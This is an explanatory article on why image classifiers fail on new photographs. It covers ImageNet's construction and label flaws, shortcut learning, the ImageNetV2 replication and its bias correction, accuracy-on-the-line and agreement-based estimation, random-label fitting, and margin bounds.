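# Generalisation errors in machine object recognition

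## How an image classifier learns a category, and what counts as an error

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Programmers supply a large number of photographs with the correct categories, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write out a rule for recognising a cat. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps.

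A classifier is only useful if it also works on photographs that were not in its training collection. This ability is called generalisation, and a wrong answer on a new photograph is informally called a generalisation error. Some of these errors are unremarkable, since any classifier will occasionally miss a blurred cat. Others are systematic. For example, a classifier that does very well on cows in fields may miss nearly every cow on a beach, and its average score may not reflect this.

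### From pixels to a loss

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) describes an image as an array indexed by row, column and colour channel. A 200-by-200-pixel photograph of a cat, with three colour channels, therefore contains 120,000 numbers. These raw numbers are a poor basis for a decision, because moving the cat a few pixels to the left changes many of them even though the cat is the same.

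The network therefore recomputes the picture in stages, or layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \phi(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ hold the weights of layer $\ell$. The layer's outputs are features, which are quantities that the network computes from the image and uses to decide the category. An early feature may be large wherever the image has an edge, and a later one may be large wherever it has something like a head or a tail. Engineers once designed such features by hand. In a deep network, as Hardt and Recht explain, the training data determine the weights.

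A cue, unlike a feature, is a property of the pictured object or scene, such as its outline, surface texture, colour or background. An experimenter can change a cue, for example by putting a cat on a beach, and record whether the classifier's answer changes. It is usually harder to identify which features inside the network produced the change.

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small templates across the image, so it applies the same templates at every position and each early feature depends on a small area. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested this design without any convolutions.

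Either way, the last layer produces one score per category. Suppose the scores for the photograph are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for fox. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "cat". (Cat's lead of 1.0 over its nearest rival is the score margin, a quantity on which some theories of generalisation rest.)

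Training usually measures how bad an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled category. If the label is cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.665$, or about 0.41. If the label were fox, the loss would be about 2.41. The loss for cat is above zero even though the answer is right, so training continues to adjust the network to raise the probability of cat.

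It pushes by changing the weights. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights $w$ would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure takes a small step of size $\eta$ the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla_w \, loss$$

The gradient for the labelled category's score is its probability minus 1, and for each other score it is that category's probability. Here that gives −0.33 for cat and 0.24 and 0.09 for the other two, so cat's score should go up and the others down. Changing the scores directly by those amounts would raise cat's probability to 0.77 and lower the loss to 0.26. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the scores only by changing the weights. Training then repeats this with other photographs, many thousands of times.

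Nothing in this calculation marks which pixels belong to the cat. Any change to the weights that raises the cat probability lowers the loss, whether it works through a feature that responds to pointed ears or one that responds to the sofa under the cat.

### Training error, test error and generalisation error

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x_i$ a training image, $y_i$ its label and $n$ the number of training images. The average loss over the training set $S$ is the empirical risk:

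$$R_S[f] = \frac{loss(f(x_1), y_1) + loss(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + loss(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a network's weights so that the resulting classifier $f$ makes $R_S[f]$ as small as possible. The weight updates above do this approximately. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_S[f]$ is the training error, the share of training images that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the same average over images that the developers kept out of training. Top-1 accuracy is 1 minus the test error, or the share of test images whose highest-scoring category is correct.

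Neither of these is quite what one wants to know. The target is the expected loss on a fresh image $X$ with label $Y$ from the training distribution $P$, that is, from the source that supplied the training images, with all its habits of selection:

$$R_P[f] = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[loss(f(X), Y)]$$

This is the risk, or generalisation error in the technical sense. The difference $R_P[f] - R_S[f]$ is the generalisation gap. Some writers also call the gap "generalisation error", which can cause confusion, because a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is good. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network. If it guesses at random among 1,000 categories, it is wrong about 99.9% of the time on both old and new images, so its gap is near zero.

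For a classifier fixed in advance, the average loss on a random sample from $P$ is an unbiased estimate of the risk, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) sets out. A held-back test set meets this condition, but the training set does not, because training picked the classifier for its low loss on those images. The estimate is also precise when the test set is large. With 50,000 test images and a true error of 24%, chance moves the measured error by only about 0.2 percentage points.

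All of this assumes that the test images and the future images both come from $P$. If future images come from another distribution $Q$, the test error still estimates $R_P[f]$, which may be very far from $R_Q[f]$. More test images from $P$ only make the estimate of $R_P[f]$ more precise. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare the ordinary test to a contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution.

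### ImageNet

Much of this research uses the ImageNet image collection, specifically the part used for an annual competition between 2010 and 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. From 2012 the classification task had 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers generally treat the validation images as the test set and report accuracy on those.

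The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, the organisers queried several image search engines, adding broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then saw the candidate images with a definition of the category and voted on whether each image contained the object. The organisers kept an image if enough workers agreed that it did. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five mistakes, a precision of 99.7%.

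That figure is easy to misread because the workers answered "is there an ox in this picture?", whereas a classifier has to answer "which of 1,000 things is this?" *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) includes a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both ImageNet categories. Under the top-1 count, "barn" is an error. Missing labels like these explain up to 60% of the errors the study examined. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate that between 15% and 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one category. They also found categories where the voting had produced wrong labels, such as "tiger cat", where many of the images show tigers. Small differences in ImageNet accuracy between two good classifiers therefore deserve some suspicion.

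The assumption that training and validation images come from a common source holds only roughly. The organisers gathered the validation images by the same method as the training images, but up to three years later. Kisel and colleagues report that the training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats, while the validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

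### Why the labels do not settle the rule

Suppose that every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every training photograph of a camel shows sand. A rule based on the animal's outline has a training error of zero, and so does a rule based on green in the lower half of the picture. Both will also have a test error of zero if the test photographs come from the same source. Empirical risk minimisation gives no reason to prefer either rule, and a larger collection with the same pattern would not change that.

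A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training images but is not part of what makes the object what it is. The link between grass and the label "cow" is spurious because a cow on a beach is still a cow. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation and works only while the correlation holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the cow as one of its main examples. Networks had failed to recognise cows in unexpected places, and one had described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

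Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Shape, number of white pixels or location would each have solved the task. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, so it had been using location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same templates everywhere in the image. Inductive bias is the name for assumptions in a network's design and training that favour one rule over another when the data do not.

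D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. They trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-50, fifty times on the same ImageNet images, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. Accuracy on the ordinary validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than ten times what chance would produce with 50,000 images. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

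The fifty networks also disagreed with one another. On ImageNet images from 113 categories of everyday objects, an average pair gave different answers 24.5% of the time. This rose to 50.9% on ObjectNet, a test set of new photographs showing the same categories in unusual settings. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than the pixelation result, because the networks were right on only about a quarter of the ObjectNet images, and there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. A larger network with far more training data had less spread on pixelated images (0.8 points), but its spread was still 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. These results are from 2020 and the networks are now old, but equal test scores do not imply that networks have learned the same rules, whichever model is used.

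Some shortcuts fit the training data better than the sound rule does, rather than equally well. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink carries extra information, and the best possible rule on the training distribution has to use it. Training might have found a sound rule in the cow example, but in this case even perfect training produces a classifier that fails on patients whom no doctor has yet examined.

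### Four kinds of change at test time

How much a shortcut reduces accuracy depends on what changes between training and use. If only the photographs are new, the grass rule does not reduce accuracy. Errors on new examples from the same source have other causes, such as unusual poses, ambiguous pictures, or overfitting, where a rule fits accidental features of the training images and fails on similar images. The ordinary test error includes errors from all these causes.

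A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training and test images. The mildest kind changes only the proportions of subgroups. Suppose nine in ten cows in the training photographs stand on grass and one in ten on sand, with the reverse for camels. A classifier that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel is right on 90% of new photographs from the same source. If the test set instead shows each animal equally often on grass and sand, accuracy falls to 50%, although every type of picture in it also occurred in training. The classifier gets every cow on sand wrong, and because of such failures researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

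A domain is a group of images with a common origin or style, such as one hospital's slides or a set of pencil sketches. A new domain contains a kind of image that was absent from training. Reweighting the old subgroups cannot predict the result, because no subgroup of colour photographs behaves like a pencil sketch. A sketched cow has no grass around it and no brown hide, so the classifier's answer depends on whichever features still respond to the lines.

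An image may also show an object that fits none of the classifier's categories. If the cat, dog and fox classifier is given a photograph of a toaster, softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the three animals. If the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.67. No available answer is correct, so top-1 accuracy does not apply. Researchers instead test whether the scores for unfamiliar objects differ enough from those for familiar ones that a user could reject the unfamiliar objects.

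## New test photographs for ImageNet: every model loses accuracy

The simplest way to check a classifier's test score is to collect new photographs by the old procedure and test it again. If the new photographs come from the same source, the score should change only by chance. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small photographs in ten categories. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs.

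### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10's images came from a much larger collection called Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues drew new candidates from it and kept the same mix of search keywords within each category. Paid students had labelled the originals, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new images following the original instructions. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

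For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr and used only images uploaded around the time of the original collection, since objects such as mobile phones have changed a lot in appearance. Mechanical Turk workers then did the same selection task as for the original collection, in grids of 48 images, with at least ten workers judging each image. The researchers then chose ten images per category, 10,000 in total, and removed mislabelled ones by hand to produce ImageNetV2. They kept both new sets small because the original collectors might have used up the easy images, in which case a large new set would have contained more hard ones.

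Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. An older type of classifier, based on hand-designed features called Fisher vectors, fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. The best model's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five highest-scoring ones, fell from 96% to 90%. That is lower than the 93% that the best entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition reached on the original images.

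### Three possible causes

Let $R_T$ be a model's error on the old test set $T$ and $R_{T'}$ its error on the new test set $T'$. Let $R_P$ and $R_{P'}$ be its risks, or expected errors, on the distributions behind the two sets. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

$$R_{T'} - R_T = (R_P - R_T) + (R_{P'} - R_P) + (R_{T'} - R_{P'})$$

The last bracket is a generalisation gap, which on images held out of training comes only from chance. Chance variation is too small to explain the loss of accuracy, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval for the accuracy extends only about 2 percentage points either way.

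The bracket $R_P - R_T$ is the adaptivity gap. For years, researchers had compared networks on the same ImageNet validation images and kept the designs and settings that scored best there. Some of those choices may suit only these 50,000 images, in which case the old score was too high. The remaining bracket, $R_{P'} - R_P$, is the distribution gap, which arises if the new photographs differ systematically from the old ones despite the care taken.

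A drop in one model's accuracy could come from over-tuning or from a difference in the photographs, so Recht and colleagues compared dozens of models from about a decade of research. Later models come after many more rounds of tuning. If over-tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most accuracy, and in the extreme case accuracy would have risen only on the old photographs. Instead, from AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 points on the new ones. The ranking also barely changed. AlexNet was 64th on both test sets, and the top model on the old photographs came third on the new ones.

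Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap is the main cause. They concede that they can't rule out over-tuning that accounts for the same number of points in every model's loss, because that would leave both the ranking and the gains intact. Years of competition did little damage, and one explanation they suggest is that researchers compare only a narrow range of models, all trained by similar methods on the same images. Such models may be too similar for any of them to fit the test set's quirks much better than the rest.

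### The fitted line and effective robustness

Plotted against each other, the old and new ImageNet accuracies lie close to a straight line:

$$new = 1.11 \times old - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, a widely used convolutional network, scored 78.3% on the old images. For the new ones, the line predicts 86.9 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the network scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness, the amount by which its accuracy on the new images exceeds what its accuracy on the old ones predicts, is therefore 0.3 percentage points, or practically nothing.

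This measure helps distinguish robustness to distribution shift from a general gain in accuracy. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 5 points on ImageNetV2 and by 4.5 points on the old images. The network has only moved along the line, as any better network would. Recht and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist deliberately altered images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 lay almost exactly on the line. CLIP, a family of models trained to match web images with their captions, is the best-known exception to this pattern.

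The straight line works badly for weak models. It gives the Fisher-vector classifier 18.8%, and the classifier scored 24.1%, which would make a crude old method the most robust in the study. The trouble is the percentage scale. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100, so a straight line with a slope other than 1 must go wrong somewhere. Later papers therefore fit the line on the probit scale, which Recht and colleagues had already found to fit better. It replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. On this scale, the step from 50% to 84% is as long as the step from 84% to 98%. The line becomes

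$$\Phi^{-1}(new) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(old) + v$$

For ImageNetV2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted 50 networks and obtained $u = 0.946$ and $v = -0.309$. Applied to four of the models from 2019, the two lines give the following predictions, in percent:

| Model | Old images | New images | Straight line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.1 |
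| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Best model of 2019 study | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 |

The Fisher-vector classifier's apparent robustness changes from 5.3 points to −1.0 when the line is fitted on a different scale. An effective robustness figure therefore means little unless the scale is also given. For a hypothetical network with 90% accuracy on the old images, the probit line predicts about 82% on the new ones, so better networks should lose less accuracy but still lose some.

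Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Every network has a skill $s$, and it classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$accuracy = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

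On the probit scale, accuracy is the fraction inside the brackets, which increases linearly with skill. Two test sets with different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give two such linear equations, and eliminating $s$ shows that the two probit-scale accuracies are linearly related. If the new images are equally varied in difficulty but harder on average, then $u = 1$ and $v$ is negative.

If $u = 1$ and $v = -0.3$, the new images are harder by the same amount for every network. A network that scores 56.5% on the old images then scores 44.6% on the new ones, and one that scores 82.9% scores 74.2%. The gap between them grows from 26.4 points to 29.6, a slope of 1.12 in percentage points, although neither network is more robust than the other. Slightly harder photographs would therefore produce a slope above 1 anyway. Such a slope still counts against the extreme case, in which progress on ImageNet was an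 illusion, but it does not rule out a little over-tuning.

### How easily people recognise the new photographs

To see how the photographs might differ, Recht and colleagues looked at selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its category. An image that every worker selects as a throne is usually a plain picture of one, while an image with a low frequency may be cluttered, unusual or not clearly a throne. To make ImageNetV2 match the old test set in this respect, the researchers had mixed old validation images into the workers' grids, measured their selection frequencies, and chosen new images to match that distribution. The average selection frequency was 0.71 for the old images and 0.73 for the new.

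They also built two easier test sets from the same Flickr candidates. When they took only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average selection frequency was 0.85 and accuracy fell by 3.2 points compared with the old test set. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each category, the average selection frequency was 0.93 and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. On ImageNetV2 itself, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, as much as the whole spread between the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet and its close imitations.

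If the matching had gone slightly wrong, much of the drop could be an artefact. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. They explain the problem with coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with the fair coins that also landed heads all ten times. Those fair coins are still fair, so about half of their next ten flips will be tails.

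The Flickr candidates are like the fair coins, since no one had filtered them, and many were poor examples of their category. A candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was often a mediocre image with a lucky reading. An old ImageNet image with the same reading had already passed one round of selection and was more likely to deserve it. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidates. With $n$ workers per image, the supposedly matched set is a mixture, and the share of it that looks like the unfiltered candidates is

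$$\frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, this is 4/14, or 29%. Forty workers would bring it down to 9%.

They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The new images had previously had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, but now they averaged 80.7%, compared with 85.2% for the old. Both averages are higher than in the 2019 study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record. But the bias also appears in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

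Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker readings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Readings from 40 workers are still noisy, so Engstrom and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of the true selection frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This correction also lowered their estimate of the line's slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which is no longer clearly above 1. The exact size of the remaining drop depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and a cruder correction left 4.6 points. None of the corrections account for some workers selecting more images than others overall, which could explain part of the remaining drop.

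The correction helps explain the networks' loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 but doesn't reduce it. They still score nearly 12 points lower on photographs that are correctly labelled and that most people recognise. About 8 of those points come from images that people were also less ready to select. Networks are very sensitive to how clear an example a photograph is, and an ordinary test score depends on how strictly the collectors filtered for clarity.

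### The line on other kinds of shift

A new set of Flickr photographs is a very mild shift, so the line might not have held for other shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or collected more than 3,000 models and tested them on many kinds of shifted images. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1. It was still 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images, with accuracy measured only on the worst-performing region of the world.

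This regularity is much tighter than theory had suggested. Classical guarantees only limit the difference between the two accuracies to some distance between the two distributions. That distance is usually large, so under these guarantees a network with 90% accuracy on the original images could have almost any accuracy on the shifted ones. Miller and colleagues found that the type of model hardly mattered. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new image the label of the most similar training images, lay on the same lines as neural networks. Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, moved a model along the line but not off it.

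The relation was much looser when the researchers added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with the same original accuracy ranged from chance level to 95%. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed one line ($R^2$ of 0.88), and the other networks followed a different line with far more scatter ($R^2$ of 0.54).

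In those cases, a model's original accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on shifted images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describes other conditions, in which the relationship reverses and the models with the best original accuracy do worst on shifted images. This happens when the training data contains wrong labels, the network is trained until it reproduces them, and there are many nuisance features, which are features with no bearing on the category.

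The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier that adds up weighted features and chooses between two categories by the sign of the total. To reproduce a wrong label, it has to use something peculiar to that one image, so it gives small weights to nuisance features. These weights do little harm on new images from the same source. But if an image has a correct total of +2 and a shift moves every nuisance feature by one unit in the direction that lowers the total, ten nuisance weights of 0.1 reduce it to +1, which is still correct, while fifty reduce it to −3, which is wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help if the same share of labels is wrong, because the number of wrong labels grows too. In simulations of this kind, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

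They also produced the reversal with images, by training more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region of the world was spuriously correlated with the label, and corrupting the training labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher original accuracy did worse on the shifted images. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on the noisy labels stopped before the fit was perfect. Corruption on that scale is far worse than anything in ImageNet, so the result does not cast doubt on the ImageNetV2 line. It matters more for people who train on carelessly labelled data and choose the network with the best ordinary test score.

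### Estimating accuracy without labels

The line would be most useful for predicting how well a classifier will do on unlabelled photographs from a new place, but finding it requires labels for those photographs. Baek and colleagues found a way round this by measuring the agreement between pairs of networks, which is the share of images on which both give the same answer, right or wrong, and so requires no labels. Agreement on the new images plotted against agreement on the old ones also follows a line on the probit scale, and where the models' accuracies lie close to their line, the two lines nearly coincide.

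The user first runs several networks on both sets of images and plots each pair's agreement on the new images against its agreement on the old ones. If the points do not form a line, the user should not trust the estimate. If they do, the user applies the line's slope and intercept to each network's accuracy on the old, labelled images. For ImageNetV2 the slope is 0.972 and the intercept is −0.274. ResNet-152's accuracy of 78.3% on the old images is 0.782 on the probit scale. The line maps this to 0.487, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 68.7% on the new images, compared with a true accuracy of 67.0%.

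A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new images, estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. Another method, which counts how often a network's confidence exceeds a threshold set on the old images, had an average error of only 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, but it tends to fail for networks with low accuracy on the new images. Agreement works for those networks too. Nobody has fully explained why agreement works, since two networks can agree on a wrong answer. For classifiers other than neural networks, the agreement line and the accuracy line do not match.

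*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored the methods only on how well they ranked the models, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. Agreement scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.850 on CIFAR-10.1. Sorting the models by their old accuracy already gives nearly the right order on ImageNetV2, so the score there is less impressive than it looks. Agreement passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.7 on 20 of the 29 test sets. On the tissue slides it scored −0.637, so a user who trusted the ranking would have tended to pick the worse models.

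The methods did especially badly when the test images were a subgroup that contradicts a spurious correlation. A pooled score can also hide a drop in accuracy on such a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of a test set, a 20-point fall in its accuracy lowers the total by only one point, and the model stays close to the line. Yu and colleagues used the worst subgroup alone as the test set in three collections. Agreement scored 0.473 on birds against misleading backgrounds, 0.162 on portraits where hair colour correlated with sex in the training images, and −0.530 on chest X-rays. In the portraits, the networks had learned to associate blond hair with women and tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence therefore overrate these answers.

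Splitting the test images into groups does not by itself cause the failure. Yu and colleagues tested each category separately in PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles with no strong spurious correlation, and agreement scores ranged from 0.677 to 0.916.

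## Networks that fit random labels: what the margin does and does not predict

Agreement between networks can estimate accuracy only after someone has collected images from the new source. Learning theorists have long wanted to predict how well a network will do on new images from the original source, using only the training images and the weights. Their traditional method was to measure how many different labellings a classifier could fit. An experiment in 2016 showed that this method does not work for large neural networks.

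### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and gave each one a label drawn at random from the ten categories. One frog might now have the label "truck" and the next one "ship". No rule connects these images with their labels, so one might expect training to stall. Instead, the networks learned the random labels almost perfectly with unchanged training settings, and training time grew only by a small constant factor. The table gives accuracies in percent:

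| Network | Weights | Random labels, training | Random labels, test | True labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Three hidden layers, no convolutions | 1.74 million | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| One hidden layer, no convolutions | 1.21 million | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

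With true labels, all four networks also reached 100% on the training images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted random labels when the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 images with random noise.

Classical theory explains generalisation by what a classifier is unable to fit. If a simple rule could not have matched most labellings of a large sample, then its success on the actual labels is unlikely to be luck. Rademacher complexity is one measure of this ability. For two categories, coded as +1 and −1, it is

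$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is the result of a coin flip, also +1 or −1, and $h$ ranges over all the classifiers that the network could become. If some choice of weights matches every sequence of flips, the value is 1, and the resulting bound allows any generalisation gap at all. Zhang and colleagues' networks come close to this. They also proved that a network with two layers can fit any labelling of $n$ images of $d$ numbers each with only $2n + d$ weights. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what their smallest network had.

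The deeper problem is that this complexity does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why a network generalises better when trained on true labels than on random ones. The small Inception network has the same complexity in both cases, but its gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

Regularisation, meaning techniques that restrain a network during training, does not seem to fully explain how networks generalise despite their excess capacity. Common examples are weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, dropout, which switches off random features, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Using all three raised ImageNet test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but accuracy without them was already far above chance. With dropout and weight decay on, the network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

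Another possible answer is that training reaches only simple networks, even though complicated ones exist. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels also count against this answer. If training could reach only simple networks, it should have failed to fit the random labels, leaving some training error. Any explanation therefore has to use a property of the particular network that training produced from particular labels.

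### The score margin and why it needs normalising

A natural candidate is how decisively the network gets its training images right. The score margin is the correct category's score minus the highest score of any other category:

$$margin = s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k$$

The earlier cat photograph, with scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for fox, has a margin of 1.0. If the label were dog, the margin would be −1.0, and a negative margin means a wrong answer.

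Suppose we multiply all the weights in the last layer, and any constants it adds, by ten. The scores become 20, 10 and 0, and the margin becomes 10. The classifier still gives the same answer on every image, so its test accuracy is unchanged. But the probability of cat rises from 0.67 to 0.99995, and the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.41 to 0.00005. Training therefore tends to keep enlarging the weights after the network classifies every training image correctly, and a large raw margin may only mean that training ran for a long time.

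A guarantee that divides by the raw margin cannot be valid, because one could make the bound as small as one liked by scaling up the weights, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. The margin has to be compared with some measure of the network's scale.

### The margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that does this. For $n$ training images, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network and every threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

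$$R_P[f] \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|_2 \, C}{\gamma \, n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The left side is the risk. On the right, $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training images with a margin of $\gamma$ or less. An image that the network classifies correctly but with a small margin can therefore still increase $\hat{R}_\gamma$.

The fraction is the complexity term. The spectral complexity $C$ is the product of two factors. The first multiplies together the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input, which limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. The second measures how far the weights are from those of a reference network, which the user fixes in advance. If $C$ is small, the scores cannot change abruptly, so a large margin on one image carries over to similar images. $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all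 squared pixel values in the training set. It grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many images halve the fraction if $C$ and $\gamma$ stay the same. $W$ is the size of the largest layer or input and has little effect because only its logarithm appears. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithms.

Raising the threshold $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but can count more images as failures. The cat photograph, with its margin of 1.0, passes at $\gamma = 0.5$ but fails at $\gamma = 2$, where the complexity term is a quarter as large. Multiplying the last layer by ten no longer helps, because $C$ also grows tenfold and cancels the gain in margin.

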